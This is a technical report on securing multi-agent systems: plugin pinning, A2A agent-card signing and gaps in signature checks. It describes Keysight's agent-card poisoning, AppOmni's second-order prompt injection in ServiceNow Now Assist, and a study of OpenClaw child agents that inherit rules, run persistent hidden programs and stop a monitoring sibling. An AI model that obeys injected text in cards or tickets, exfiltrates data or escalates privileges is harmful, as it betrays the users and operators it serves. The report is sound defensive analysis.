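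| In the approved plugin | What the hash covers | How to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and scripts | Their full contents | Nothing more to do |
| A link to a web page | The address | Copy the page into the plugin |
| An instruction to install other software | The software's name | Give an exact version and its hash |
| A reference to a branch | The branch's name | Replace it with a commit hash |
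| A remote MCP server | The address | None; limit what the agent sends and what it can do with the answers |

Suppose the software company pins its code reviewer's security review skill, whose instructions include consulting a web page that lists common false alarms. Months later, someone adds a line to the page saying that warnings about the payments folder are harmless. Every reviewer the parent spawns afterward may read that line and approve code it should have questioned. The skill's hash still matches, and the reviewer hasn't installed or run anything that a scanner could catch. If the company had copied the page into the skill, the new line would have reached the reviewer only after somebody approved a new version.

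### Security fixes stop arriving too

When a plugin is pinned, people have to learn that a repaired version exists before they can approve it. Pinning had the same drawback for the copies of Gemini CLI that had to be upgraded by hand in April.

Vendors don't always announce security fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, that could let a hostile MCP server run code on a developer's Windows machine. OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, fixed it on 28 September without an advisory or a CVE number. Pillar Security, which had reported the flaw, made it public on 19 October. Operators who had pinned an older version had no warning for those three weeks. Tools that search for known flaws by CVE number would have missed it even after the disclosure. Anthropic's repair of Plugin4Shell was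 similar, since someone relying on the release notes would have seen no reason to update quickly.

Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, advises turning off automatic updates wherever an agent doesn't fully verify what it fetches. This is sensible for plugins, but freezing the harness as well would be a mistake, because only a new version of the harness can add the missing verification. Operators already depend on the harness's maker, so they can reasonably let the harness update automatically while holding third-party plugin updates for review.

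Some operators may prefer to delay plugin updates by a fixed time so that other people find the problems first. In the July campaign, a one-day delay would have avoided both infected Python packages, but even two weeks would not have been enough for the skills. A delay also leaves known flaws unpatched for just as long, so security fixes need a faster route.

Each pinned plugin therefore needs someone to watch for new versions and read them. Pinning makes the reading easier because Git can show exactly which lines differ between the approved commit and the new one. For the code reviewer, the changes may be a few sentences of instructions that an engineer can read in a minute, though any new link needs a closer look.

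## A2A agent cards: what a signature proves about a remote agent

An operator can pin a plugin by hashing its files, but when a parent agent delegates work to an agent on another organisation's server, the operator gets only an agent card, a description that the other organisation normally writes itself. Version 1.0 of the A2A protocol defines how a publisher can sign its card. A valid signature shows which key signed the card and that the card hasn't changed since, but it shows very little about the agent.

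### Handing work to someone else's agent

A2A is an open standard that lets agents from different makers find and pass tasks to each other. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), Google launched it in April 2025 and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The Agentic AI Foundation, a branch of the Linux Foundation that also looks after MCP, has hosted it since August 2026. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the standard, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft support it in their cloud services.

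Google's *How A2A is Building a World of Collaborative Agents* gives the example of FoldRun, an agent that predicts the shapes of proteins. A Gemini CLI user can give it a protein sequence, and FoldRun chooses which of three prediction models suits the molecule. Meanwhile, the user's own agent can work on other parts of the research.

When a parent spawns a child agent, the parent's framework creates the child and can set its tools and sandbox. A remote agent is already running, often for many customers, and the parent only opens a task with it. The remote agent may reject the task, and the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* doesn't guarantee that the parent's request to cancel a task will succeed. By design, the parent never sees the remote agent's tools, memory or plans. The parent's framework doesn't control the remote agent's code or model, so it can't apply its own sandbox or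 tool limits to them.

The question of origin is the same, though, because the parent still sends the agent information and acts on its answers. If the software company sends its code reviews to a vendor's agent, a false approval does as much damage as one from a hostile local child agent, and the vendor also gets a copy of the code. The operator can still decide whether to call the agent, what to send it, which credentials to present and how far to rely on the answer, but these decisions are hard to make sensibly without knowing whose agent it is.

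### How a parent chooses from the cards

An agent card is a JSON document (JSON is a text format for structured data). The publisher normally puts it at a fixed path on its own domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. A parent's framework can also get cards from a registry or from its own configuration. These fields matter most for trust:

| Field | What it holds | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `name`, `description` | What the agent is called and what it is for | Yes |
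| `skills` | Advertised abilities, with tags and sample requests | Yes |
| `supportedInterfaces` | The addresses that accept tasks, in order of preference | Yes |
| `securitySchemes` | How callers must identify themselves | No |
| `provider` | The name and website of the organisation behind the agent | No |
| `signatures` | Digital signatures over the rest of the card | No |

A "skill" in a card is only a claim about what the agent can do, unlike the installable skills on ClawHub.

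The parent's model typically chooses an agent by comparing the task with each card's description and skills. A2A has no fixed vocabulary for skills, so Ghumare expects operators to leave the matching to a model or write their own routing table. The framework then takes the first address it can use from the chosen card, obtains the kind of credentials the card specifies, and sends the task.

The parent therefore relies on the publisher's description at every step. Even honest publishers have a reason to make that description flattering, because it determines how much work they get. Ghumare tells developers that the sample requests are closer to product copy than documentation.

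### Signing and checking a card

The publisher signs an agent card with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signature covers an exact sequence of characters, but two programs can write the same card in JSON with its fields in different orders. According to the documentation for *car-a2a 0.6.0*, an A2A library for Rust, this is why both sides first convert the card to a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it.

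The publisher signs the card in five steps:

1. It leaves out the `signatures` field, because a signature can't cover itself, and most fields that only repeat a default value.
2. It sorts the remaining fields and removes unnecessary spaces, following a standard called the JSON Canonicalization Scheme.
3. It writes a short header with the signing algorithm, the key's ID and, optionally, an address where clients can find the public key.
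4. It signs the header and the canonical card together with its private key.
5. It adds the header and the signature to the card's `signatures` field.

A client that wants to check the card does much the same in reverse:

1. It takes a signature from the card and reads the header.
2. It finds the public key, either at the address in the header or in a store of keys that it already trusts.
3. It removes the `signatures` field and puts the rest of the card into canonical form again.
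4. It uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that text, and rejects the card if it doesn't.

Developers can easily mishandle default values. If a publisher deliberately sets an optional field to its default, such as `streaming: false`, that field has to stay in the canonical form. The specification includes this requirement in its rules on canonical form but omits it from its list of checking steps. A developer who follows only the list could write a checker that rejects valid cards, and an operator might well turn off a checker that kept rejecting them.

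Suppose the vendor's card, cut down to two fields, has this canonical form:

```
{"name":"Code Reviewer","supportedInterfaces":[{"protocolBinding":"GRPC","protocolVersion":"1.0","url":"review.example.com:443"}]}
```

If a registry stores the card with the fields in another order and some extra spaces, the client still arrives at this exact line, and the signature matches. Now suppose someone changes the address so that tasks go to a different server:

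```
{"name":"Code Reviewer","supportedInterfaces":[{"protocolBinding":"GRPC","protocolVersion":"1.0","url":"review.example.net:443"}]}
```

The vendor's signature was made for the first line, so the check on the second line fails. Only someone with the vendor's private key can make a signature for the second line that matches the vendor's public key. The check would also fail if a single word of the agent's name were changed.

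### Signing and checking are both optional

Under the A2A specification, "Agent Cards MAY be digitally signed" and "Clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting an Agent Card". In technical standards, MAY makes something optional, and SHOULD recommends it but lets developers skip it for a good reason. A client can therefore follow the standard and still accept an unsigned card. In AG2, an agent framework that supports A2A, developers have to turn on signing and checking separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*.

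Another passage in the specification recommends that clients check signatures "when present". This rule is weaker because anyone who alters a card can also delete its signatures, making the card look as if it was never signed. A client that fails closed would refuse unsigned cards, at least from publishers it knows to sign their cards. The signature checker in A2A's Python library reports an error if a card has no signature, but it runs only if the developer calls it.

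An encrypted web connection already provides some of the same assurance as a signature, because it confirms that the client has reached the domain it asked for. The signature adds most when the client gets the card from somewhere else, such as a registry or its own cache, because it stays attached to the card after the original connection no longer protects it.

### What a valid signature leaves open

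The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) describes signed cards in version 1.0 as a feature for "cryptographic identity verification". A signature verifies identity only if the client already knows whose key it is using. The signer writes the signature's header, which can give the key's location, so a client that accepts any key it finds this way would also accept an impostor's copy of the vendor's card. The `provider` field doesn't prevent this, because the signature check doesn't compare the organisation named there with the owner of the key.

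Ghumare also says that the signature protects the card's integrity, and that the client has to decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

| Claim | Does a valid signature establish it? |
|---|---|
| The holder of this key signed the card | Yes |
| Nobody has altered the card since | Yes |
| The key belongs to the organisation named in the card | Only if the client got the key from a source it trusts |
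| The description is true | No |
| The agent behaves well | No |
| The signer deserves trust | No |

If the vendor replaces the model behind its code reviewer with a cheaper one that misses more flaws, the card stays the same, so its signature remains valid. The software company could notice the change only from worse reviews. The signature would also remain valid if an attacker took over the vendor's server. A pinned skill that links to a changeable web page has the same weakness, but here the whole agent can change.

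The specification also doesn't require a signature to have an expiry date, so a two-year-old card can pass the check as long as its key is still valid. If the vendor has since given up the address in the card, a stranger may be able to register that address, as AIR did with the abandoned links in 925 skills.

### Misleading text in a card

A card's description can also contain a prompt injection. *Agent Card Poisoning*, published in March 2026 by the network-testing company Keysight, describes a simulated hotel booking in which a parent agent held a guest's name, travel dates and payment card details. The parent had already collected the available agents' cards, and the hotel agent's description contained instructions aimed at the parent's model. The model followed them and sent the booking details to an outside address. It then passed the booking to the hotel agent as usual, so a real guest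 might not have noticed anything.

Keysight's parent agent was an easy target because it pasted every card whole into the model's prompt, and the model had tools that could send data to any address. Keysight gives no success rate, and it sells a testing product that includes this attack. The work is good evidence that a card can take control of a parent agent, but it doesn't show how often this would happen to a better-protected parent.

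Checking the signature would catch the attack if an outsider had inserted the text into an honest vendor's card, but not if the publisher wrote the text itself and signed the card. Since the parent's model read all the cards while planning, a malicious card could presumably do harm even if the model chose another agent. The framework should therefore check the signer before the model reads any of the card. An operator could also replace the publisher's description with its own and let the parent send data only to approved addresses.

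### Accepted signers, revoked keys and a registry

*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from the software company API7, recommends a trust policy that covers which signers to accept, how to obtain their keys, which algorithms to allow, and what to do when a key or card is revoked. The operator could handle the first two by getting a key directly from each organisation it accepts, perhaps when they agree a contract, and recording which addresses that organisation's cards may use. The client then doesn't need to look up a key at an address that a stranger supplied.

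Revocation matters because a thief with the vendor's private key can sign cards that pass every check. The specification forbids clients to use expired or revoked keys, but the operator has to make sure clients learn of a revocation in time. If a client caches keys for a week, a stolen key may keep working for a week after the vendor revokes it. The client also needs to recheck cards it accepted before the revocation. A vendor can replace a key without interrupting service to its customers, because a card can have several signatures at once.

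A2A has no standard registry, so Ghumare expects operators with many agents to build or buy one. Like OpenClaw's allowlist for native children, a curated registry would limit a parent to approved agents. It could also store a hash of each approved card and hold back any new version for review, even one with a valid signature.

The registry would also have to handle extended cards. An agent can offer a longer card to signed-in callers and may show different callers different versions. The specification recommends that the client use this card in place of the public one for the rest of the session. Approval of the public card doesn't cover anything the extended card adds, so the client should check the extended card separately.

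A remote agent can also ask for more access after it has started work. A2A has a task state in which the agent pauses and explains what credential or approval it needs. The parent may pass the request up to its own caller, so the request can go through several agents before it reaches a person. The specification recommends sending any credential directly to the agent that needs it, because every agent in between could otherwise read it. An operator would do well to have a person decide these requests, since nothing in the agent card shows whether a particular request is reasonable.

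A remote agent's answers need checking too. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* reports that engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, put three of their assistant's specialist agents behind A2A. They found that the protocol carried neither the identity of the person asking nor enough information about sources for a second person to check an answer. They would choose A2A again, but an operator who needs the asker's identity or the source information has to add it.

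### Tying a card to the program that serves it

An operator may also want proof that the program answering at an address is the one meant to serve the card. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) describes a way to get this proof on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. The design is part of Kagenti, an open-source project for managing agents on Kubernetes, and uses SPIRE, which issues identity certificates to running programs.

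When an agent starts, a helper program obtains a certificate from SPIRE and uses the matching private key to sign the agent's card. The signature includes the certificate. Kagenti checks that the certificate came from the cluster's SPIRE system and compares the identity in it with the identity that is allowed to serve the card. A program running under another account can't get the payment agent's certificate, even if it copies the payment agent's card.

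The cluster's administrators choose what happens if the identities don't match. In audit mode, Kagenti records a warning but still treats the card as trusted, so it doesn't stop an impostor. This mode is useful while a company is still finding its own configuration mistakes. In strict mode, Kagenti marks the card as untrusted and can cut the agent off from almost all network traffic.

Red Hat points out that an attacker who gets into the agent's build process could put an altered card into the genuine agent, and the identity check would still pass. Red Hat is exploring a second signature, made when the software is built, to show which build process produced the card. It also plans finer rules on which callers may reach which agents. Red Hat presents all this as work in progress rather than as part of a supported product.

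The certificate identifies the account a program runs under, but it doesn't show which model the program uses or what instructions it has. Researchers have proposed more detailed certificates for child agents that a parent spawns itself. Red Hat's design also works best inside one organisation, where the same people run the agents and the system that identifies them. If the software company's vendor used it, the certificates would come from the vendor's own SPIRE system, and the software company would presumably have to trust what the vendor said was running on its machines.

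## ServiceNow Now Assist: when every agent comes from a trusted source

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run help desks and other internal services. Its Now Assist agents can find and recruit one another. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni reported a test in which this let a user with very little access obtain the contents of a support ticket they weren't allowed to read. Both agents in the test were ServiceNow's own, so using signatures to confirm their origin would not have prevented the leak.

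ServiceNow (2026) announced in May that it was combining Now Assist with two other products under the name ServiceNow Otto, and newer pages of its manual use that name.

### How one agent finds another

Now Assist agents specialize in different tasks, such as sorting tickets or updating records. An agent that can't finish a task with its own tools can get help from another, even if nobody has put the two in the same workflow. According to AppOmni, a background component called the ReAct Engine passes information and tasks between agents. When it needs an agent for a task, another component, the Orchestrator, searches for the most suitable one.

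Recruitment depends on three conditions, and at the time of the test ServiceNow's defaults met all of them:

- The language model must support discovery. Customers could choose ServiceNow's own model or one from Azure OpenAI as the default for conversations, and both supported it.
- The agents must be on the same team. Now Assist automatically groups agents that share a chat assistant into one team.
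- The agent must be discoverable. Now Assist marks agents as discoverable when someone publishes them.

An administrator who publishes two agents to the same assistant lets each recruit the other, probably without considering the two together. In a team of ten, each agent can recruit the other nine, which makes 90 possible routes.

### The test

Aaron Costello, who then led AppOmni's security research, put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One could read and summarise tickets, and the other could read, create and update many kinds of task records, including tickets. He also created an ordinary user account that could file tickets but couldn't read other people's, and used it to file a ticket with instructions for an agent in the description.

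The instructions had no effect until the administrator asked the first agent to handle the ticket. The agent then followed the instructions and recruited the second agent, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the ordinary user's own ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection, because the attacker leaves the text in a record and somebody else's agent reads it later. In other tests, agents gave a user the administrator role and emailed the contents of records to an outside address. The possible damage depends on which tools the team's agents have.

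AppOmni gives no success rate and describes only its own tests. ServiceNow confirmed that agents are meant to work this way, which is good evidence for the mechanism but not for how often an attack would succeed. Researchers at Unit 42 found a similar problem with cooperating agents on Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications, but Bedrock's built-in filter stopped the attacks once the researchers turned it on.

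### Whose permissions the second agent used

The second agent acted with the administrator's permissions. By default, a Now Assist agent runs as a "dynamic user" and takes on the identity of whoever invoked it. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025) counts a parent agent as a possible invoker, so one person's identity can pass down a chain of agents.

TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones. This is slightly misleading, because both agents in the test ran for the same administrator, and the first was less powerful because it had fewer tools. Recruiting the second agent let someone who had neither the administrator's permissions nor that agent's tools have instructions carried out using both.

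Narrowing authority would not have prevented this if the rule covered only permissions, because the second agent had no more permissions than the first. A rule that also covered tools would have worked, because the first agent had no tool for changing records and so couldn't pass one on. But that rule would also prevent most useful recruitment, because an agent asks for help when it lacks the tools for the job.

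The audit trail can also obscure what happened. According to ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* (2025), tools run as the logged-in user, and users see transactions recorded under the name of the agent that carried them out. An investigator would find a genuine administrator and agent, and would have to read the ticket to learn who had asked for the copy. The law firm Reed Smith summarises interagency guidance that suggests combining individual agents' logs into one readable log for the whole system, which would at least show the ticket and the copying together.

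### What a rule about outside agents would have permitted

A rule against third-party agents would have permitted every step of this attack. An administrator made the first request, and an agent supplied by ServiceNow made the second. The recruited agent's definition also came from ServiceNow, and both agents ran on the platform the organisation had chosen.

The untrusted part was the content of the ticket. Even a filter for text from outside the organisation might have missed it, because the author had a valid account and permission to file tickets. A help desk can trust an employee to report a broken laptop without trusting them to decide which records an administrator's agent opens. Whether to trust content therefore has to depend on what the agent is about to do with it.

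One strict check would limit an agent to actions that every author of the text in its context could take personally. In AppOmni's test, the agent would have had only the permissions that the administrator and the ordinary user shared. These didn't include reading the restricted ticket, so the copy would have failed. But people often file tickets because they need someone with more access to do something for them, and this check would block that work too. A platform could block less of it by applying the limit only when one agent recruits another and letting a person approve exceptions.

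### ServiceNow's reply

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and changed its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. It also emailed customers about them and credited Costello and AppOmni, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. When AdExchanger interviewed Costello in early 2026, the feature was still on by default.

ServiceNow responded differently to another flaw that Costello reported in October 2025, which AppOmni named BodySnatcher. It let someone without an account impersonate a user whose email address they knew. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow Patches Critical AI Platform Flaw Allowing Unauthenticated User Impersonation* (2026) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts on 30 October. BodySnatcher involved a failed identity check that a patch could repair, whereas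 in the recruitment test the platform correctly applied the administrator's permissions to a request the administrator had never made.

ServiceNow has a reasonable case for letting agents recruit one another, since cooperating specialists are much of what its customers are buying. But that doesn't justify turning recruitment on for people who don't know it exists. Costello argues that organisations should have to opt in, which would keep the feature for those who want it and make someone responsible for the decision.

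### Later changes to the product

ServiceNow has since added controls that limit the damage, but its 2026 release notes list no change to the discovery defaults for agents. The most relevant control is role masking, added in December 2025, which Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, describes as a required part of setting up an agent. An administrator lists the roles (named sets of permissions) that an agent may use, and the agent gets only the listed roles that the invoking user also holds.

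ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026) sets out how masks combine when a workflow invokes an agent and the agent uses a tool. If every component runs as a dynamic user and has a mask, the tool's roles are:

user's roles ∩ workflow's list ∩ agent's list ∩ tool's list

The symbol ∩ means "only what appears in both", so each step can remove roles but never add them. Only the tools that ServiceNow calls skills can have their own list.

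Suppose an administrator has three roles, for reading tickets, editing tickets and managing users. The first agent's list contains only the reading role, while the second agent's contains reading and editing. If the first agent recruits the second and the first agent's mask carries over, the second can read the restricted ticket but can't copy it into another one. The mask presumably carries over, because a parent agent can count as the invoker. If it didn't, the second agent could copy the ticket, although neither agent could make anyone an administrator.

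Masks don't apply to agents that run as an "AI user", a separate identity with fixed roles. ServiceNow offers this option for agents that need more access than the people who invoke them, so such an agent can do things for a caller that the caller couldn't do alone. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* (2026), a workflow's AI user identity also replaces the original caller's when the system determines which roles the next agent may have. An administrator could instead confine an agent by running it as an AI user with very few roles.

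In its 2026 Australia release, ServiceNow began denying access to new kinds of agent records by default, but only for newly activated systems, according to its *Now Assist AI Agents release notes* (2026). These access lists control who may invoke an agent. They wouldn't have stopped the attack if they allowed access to the administrator, who had a legitimate reason to use both agents.

The same release turned on Now Assist Guardian by default. It detects and logs suspected prompt injections but blocks responses only if customers configure it to, according to ServiceNow's *Now Assist release notes*. Since AppOmni's attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection on, an administrator shouldn't depend on detection alone.

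In October 2026, ServiceNow announced AI Passport, a signed credential that lists what an agent may do. Help Net Security's *ServiceNow gives AI agents a passport, and limits on what they can do* (2026) reports that each agent gets its own passport, and that delegated authority narrows at each step for third-party agents. AppOmni's attack needed no third-party agent, so the narrowing would have to apply to ServiceNow's own agents too to limit such an attack.

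### AppOmni's recommended settings and their costs

| Setting | What it would have done in the test | Cost in automation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised mode for tools that change records or send email | Asked the administrator to approve the copying | A person has to approve each action, so the work can't finish unattended |
| Leave the autonomous override off | Kept supervised tools from running without approval | Workflows keep stopping for approval |
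| Separate teams for separate tasks | Kept the ticket agent from finding the record agent | Work that crosses teams needs a person or a workflow built in advance |
| Monitor agents' actions and conversations | Perhaps raised an alert when a ticket summary led to changes in records | Agents keep working, but staff have to investigate alerts, perhaps after the damage |

The override is a system property that makes tools run autonomously even if an administrator has set them to supervised mode. The Hacker News (2025) includes disabling it among the recommended steps, but ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists it as off by default. Most organisations therefore only need to check that nobody has turned it on.

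Supervised mode would probably have worked well in this test, because an administrator who asked about one ticket would have had reason to question a change involving another. It works less well for someone who approves hundreds of routine updates a day. Costello told AdExchanger that the only fix was to keep a human in the loop, and acknowledged that this undercuts the automation customers want.

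Separate teams are a better starting point for agents that must run unattended. An attack can still misuse whatever tools the team has, so an agent that reads tickets shouldn't share a team with one that can assign roles. Administrators can also make an individual agent undiscoverable. The drawback is that the chat assistant will no longer invoke that agent when a user's request matches it, according to ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* (2026).

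AppOmni has a commercial interest in the last recommendation. It launched AgentGuard, a product that monitors and blocks suspicious activity by Now Assist agents, on 19 November, the same month it published the finding (AppOmni, 2025). The other three recommendations don't require an AppOmni product. ServiceNow also has configurable email alerts for unexpected agent behaviour, which it added in the same update as role masking (*Now Assist AI agents release notes*, 2025).

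### Recruiting an agent and spawning one

A recruited agent already exists, unlike a spawned child, which the framework sets up for the task. Someone chose the recruited agent's instructions and tools when they published it, perhaps months earlier and for different callers. When a request arrives, the platform can still refuse it, limit the agent's permissions or require approval, but checking who wrote the agent will give the same result as before.

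The same check on the request should apply whether an agent spawns a child or recruits an existing agent, because either can give an attacker powers that the first agent lacks. Suppose the software company's triage agent reads bug reports from the public. A malicious report could make it spawn a child that can merge code, or recruit a release agent that already can. If the company checks only spawns, the attacker can use the release agent instead. OpenClaw's developers closed a similar gap by preventing a sandboxed agent from messaging sessions it didn't start.

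Before either kind of request goes ahead, the framework should compare the powers the second agent would bring with those the original task needs. Summarising a ticket doesn't require permission to edit a different one, so the platform could have refused AppOmni's request or asked the administrator about it. The comparison is harder when the original task is vague, such as "resolve this ticket", because almost any action might be part of it. Operators can make it easier by giving agents narrow tasks.

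A recruited agent may also work for other people after the task ends. If it keeps a memory, malicious content could pass into those later tasks.

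## What child agents inherit from a compromised parent

Malicious content can also pass from a parent agent to its children, even if the operator wrote every file they load. Cai and colleagues showed this on OpenClaw in a May 2026 study. They gave a parent agent a rule about a certain keyword, then had it spawn a child whose only job was to tell jokes about history. Nobody gave the child the rule, but it followed the rule anyway.

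The researchers, from the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, built a formal model of how agents create other agents and used it to examine three open-source frameworks: OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero. They demonstrated four weaknesses on OpenClaw and repeated the attacks with models from five more companies. They assumed that an attacker had already taken control of one agent, for example with a prompt injection in an email, and studied how far the harm could spread. They also assumed that the attacker could put text where an agent would read it but couldn't touch the operator's computer or settings.

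### A tree of agents and three rules

In the model, agents form a tree. The main agent is at the top, and every other agent has exactly one parent. When a parent creates a child, it gives the child a role, such as planning or retrieval, and a set of powers, which can include spawning and stopping other agents. It also sets how much of its own memory the child inherits. If *a* is the parent, *b* is the child and m(a) is the parent's memory, there are three modes:

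| Memory mode | What the child may inherit | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Anything in the parent's memory | m(b) ⊆ m(a) |
| Partial | Only what the parent selects, written σ(a, b) | m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b) |
| None | Nothing | m(b) = ∅ |

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left side is also on the right side. These formulas make up the model's rule on memory, one of three rules that a secure framework should never break. A child in full mode can inherit a malicious note without breaking the rule, because that mode permits it to inherit everything the parent remembers. A framework breaks the rule only if it copies more than the chosen mode allows, so somebody still has to choose a safe mode.

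The rule on termination allows an agent to stop another only if it has the power to stop agents and is either the other agent's parent or the main agent, a₀:

Terminate(a, b) ⇒ kill ∈ κ(a) and (a is b's parent or a = a₀)

Here κ(a) is the set of *a*'s powers. The paper's explanation also lets a parent stop its grandchildren, which the formula does not.

The third rule limits a child to the tools and services that its role requires. If ρ(b) is the child's role and τ(ρ(b)) is the set of resources for that role, then:

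Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))

The role rule is stricter than narrowing of authority. If reviewing code requires only reading files, giving a code reviewer command-line access breaks the role rule, even though it satisfies narrowing because the parent had that access too.

### The keyword test

Under the researchers' rule, the parent had to read a particular file and report its contents whenever a message contained the keyword. After spawning the joke-telling child, they changed the file and sent the child a message containing the keyword. The child reported the new contents. To do this, it needed only an old copy of the rule and permission to read the file, so the test doesn't establish Cai and colleagues' conclusion that inheritance is "live".

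They also claim more broadly that a child spawned in OpenClaw receives its parent's complete state, including the chat history. But according to OpenClaw's manual, by default only children with their own chat thread get a copy of the transcript (forked context), and others start with an empty one (isolated context).

The researchers tested "Version 3.13", evidently release 2026.3.13, which OpenClaw (2026) published in mid-March. OpenClaw (2026) added the option to fork an ordinary spawn later, in version 2026.4.23. The release notes for that version described clean sessions as a default that the developers were keeping, so ordinary children were probably isolated in March as well.

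Chat threads already worked differently. OpenClaw's *fix(session): prevent silent overflow on parent thread forks*, a code change that appears to predate the tested release, refers to thread sessions that inherit the parent's transcript. The researchers ran their tests on a Discord server, and their joke-teller was a session-based child, which keeps up a conversation over many messages. They say that full copying is unconditional only for such children. The most likely explanation is that the joke-teller ran in a Discord thread and started with a forked transcript.

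The rule could also have reached the child in a file. The researchers point out that OpenClaw's model decides whether to keep something in the chat history or save it to disk. In May, OpenClaw (2026) stopped giving child agents the parent's memory and user files by default, which suggests that some had been getting them.

The result therefore covers a session-based child on Discord in one release from March 2026. It is weak evidence about an ordinary background child, in that release or today. But it is still relevant to child agents in chat threads, because forking remains their default.

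The length of the parent's conversation also affects what a child inherits. According to OpenClaw's *Session keys, ids, and transcript events*, a child starts isolated if the parent's transcript exceeds about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The same parent can therefore spawn two children in the same way and pass very different amounts of context to each. OpenClaw reports which context each child got. An operator who depends on isolation can have the parent request it explicitly.

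Forking has spread to other frameworks because it is useful. Anthropic's *Week 33 · August 10–14, 2026* (2026) announced that Claude Code had turned it on by default in interactive sessions. Claude can now start a child with the full conversation, so the user doesn't have to explain the background again. Without that background, a child may repeat a mistake the user has already corrected. OpenClaw recommends using forks sparingly and writing a clear task instead.

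A child that starts with a clean transcript can still inherit injected instructions from a compromised parent. The parent writes the child's task, and OpenClaw loads two shared instruction files, AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md, into each child's context. If a prompt injection gets the parent to add a line to one of these files, every later child that loads the file will read that line.

### Tools beyond the role

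In the tested release of OpenClaw, a child agent got every tool except the ones for managing sessions. The researchers spawned a child for a task unrelated to running commands, then told it to run a disguised program and set that program to start at every login. OpenClaw didn't block any of the steps or prompt anyone to approve them.

The researchers had turned on command-line access, their main departure from the default settings. Their test shows that OpenClaw didn't limit a child's tools by role, but not that a default installation was open to this attack. OpenClaw's July manual describes an allowlist for child agents' tools, which would have prevented the attack if the operator had left the command line off the list.

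*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found the same pattern in coding agents, including Codex CLI, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. In all 45 test runs, a child could write files outside its workspace exactly when its parent could. The harnesses gave no child more write access than its parent had, but they passed on the parent's full write access when they could have reduced it.

### A child that stopped its sibling

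For the termination test, the main agent spawned one child to report the price of Bitcoin every half hour and another to update the price every ten seconds. The researchers told the first child to stop the second, and it did, although it had not created the second child. An attacker could use this to stop an agent that monitors the others. The researchers expect an operator to notice when a task disappears, but by then the attacker may have acted while the monitoring agent was stopped.

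It is puzzling that this worked, because the release the researchers tested should already have included a fix for almost the same flaw. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026), published on 13 March, describes that flaw, which let a sandboxed child redirect or stop a sibling. It rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10 and lists version 2026.3.11 as the fix.

Cai and colleagues attribute the termination to the child's own reasoning and don't identify a tool. But a model can't stop a program by reasoning alone, so the child must have used some mechanism to do it. It may have used the command line or sent a message to a session it shouldn't have been able to reach. VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-35662* (2026) describes a missing check on such messages, which OpenClaw's developers fixed only in version 2026.3.22. The mechanism matters because a registry of permitted tools can refuse requests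 to stop an agent only if it can identify them as such.

OpenClaw's current manual says that a child with no children of its own can't cancel another session's work.

### One note, three generations

The fourth weakness is outdated context. A child that copies its parent's memory gets a snapshot from the moment of the spawn, and the framework doesn't update it afterwards. Suppose the software company's framework copies the parent's whole memory at every spawn, and a member of the public files a bug report containing a false note.

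| Step | What happens | Who has the note afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The parent reads the bug report, which claims that another team has already approved the payments folder | Parent |
| 2 | The parent spawns a code reviewer | Parent, reviewer |
| 3 | An engineer spots the note and deletes it from the parent's memory | Reviewer |
| 4 | The reviewer spawns a child to look at the payments folder | Reviewer, grandchild |
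| 5 | The reviewer reports that the folder needs no further checks | Reviewer, grandchild and, in other words, the parent |

The deletion at step 3 comes too late to change the reviewer's memory, which is still m(a) as it was at t₀. It doesn't protect the grandchild either, because the grandchild inherits from the reviewer and not from the cleaned parent. The grandchild doesn't exist yet at step 3, so a list of every agent running then wouldn't have included it. By step 5, the parent has the false claim again, this time as its own reviewer's finding.

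Corrections get lost in the same way. If the engineer tells the parent at step 3 to ignore claims in bug reports, the reviewer never receives the instruction.

A task-oriented child, which does one job from a prepared prompt, is less exposed because it gets the note only if the parent puts it in that prompt. Short, specific prompts therefore reduce the spread, though the parent may include the claim because it seems relevant to the review.

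The researchers didn't test whether a child would act on a note that someone had deleted from its parent, which is a prediction of the model. In their demonstration, the main agent checked a shared file and recorded it as safe, while a child changed the file's contents. The record still listed the file as safe. Approved skills had the same gap between time of check and time of use, but this one occurred inside one operator's system. The demonstration shows that agents on OpenClaw can work from outdated information.

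### Other frameworks and other models

Cai and colleagues compare OpenClaw's design with those of Hermes and Agent Zero, but they describe no attacks on Hermes or Agent Zero.

| Weakness | OpenClaw | Hermes and Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Full copying of memory | Demonstrated | Limited to what the parent includes in the child's prompt |
| Tools beyond the role | Demonstrated | Present, but harder to exploit |
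| Outdated context | Demonstrated with a shared file | Present |
| Stopping a sibling | Demonstrated | Doesn't apply, because neither has session-based children |

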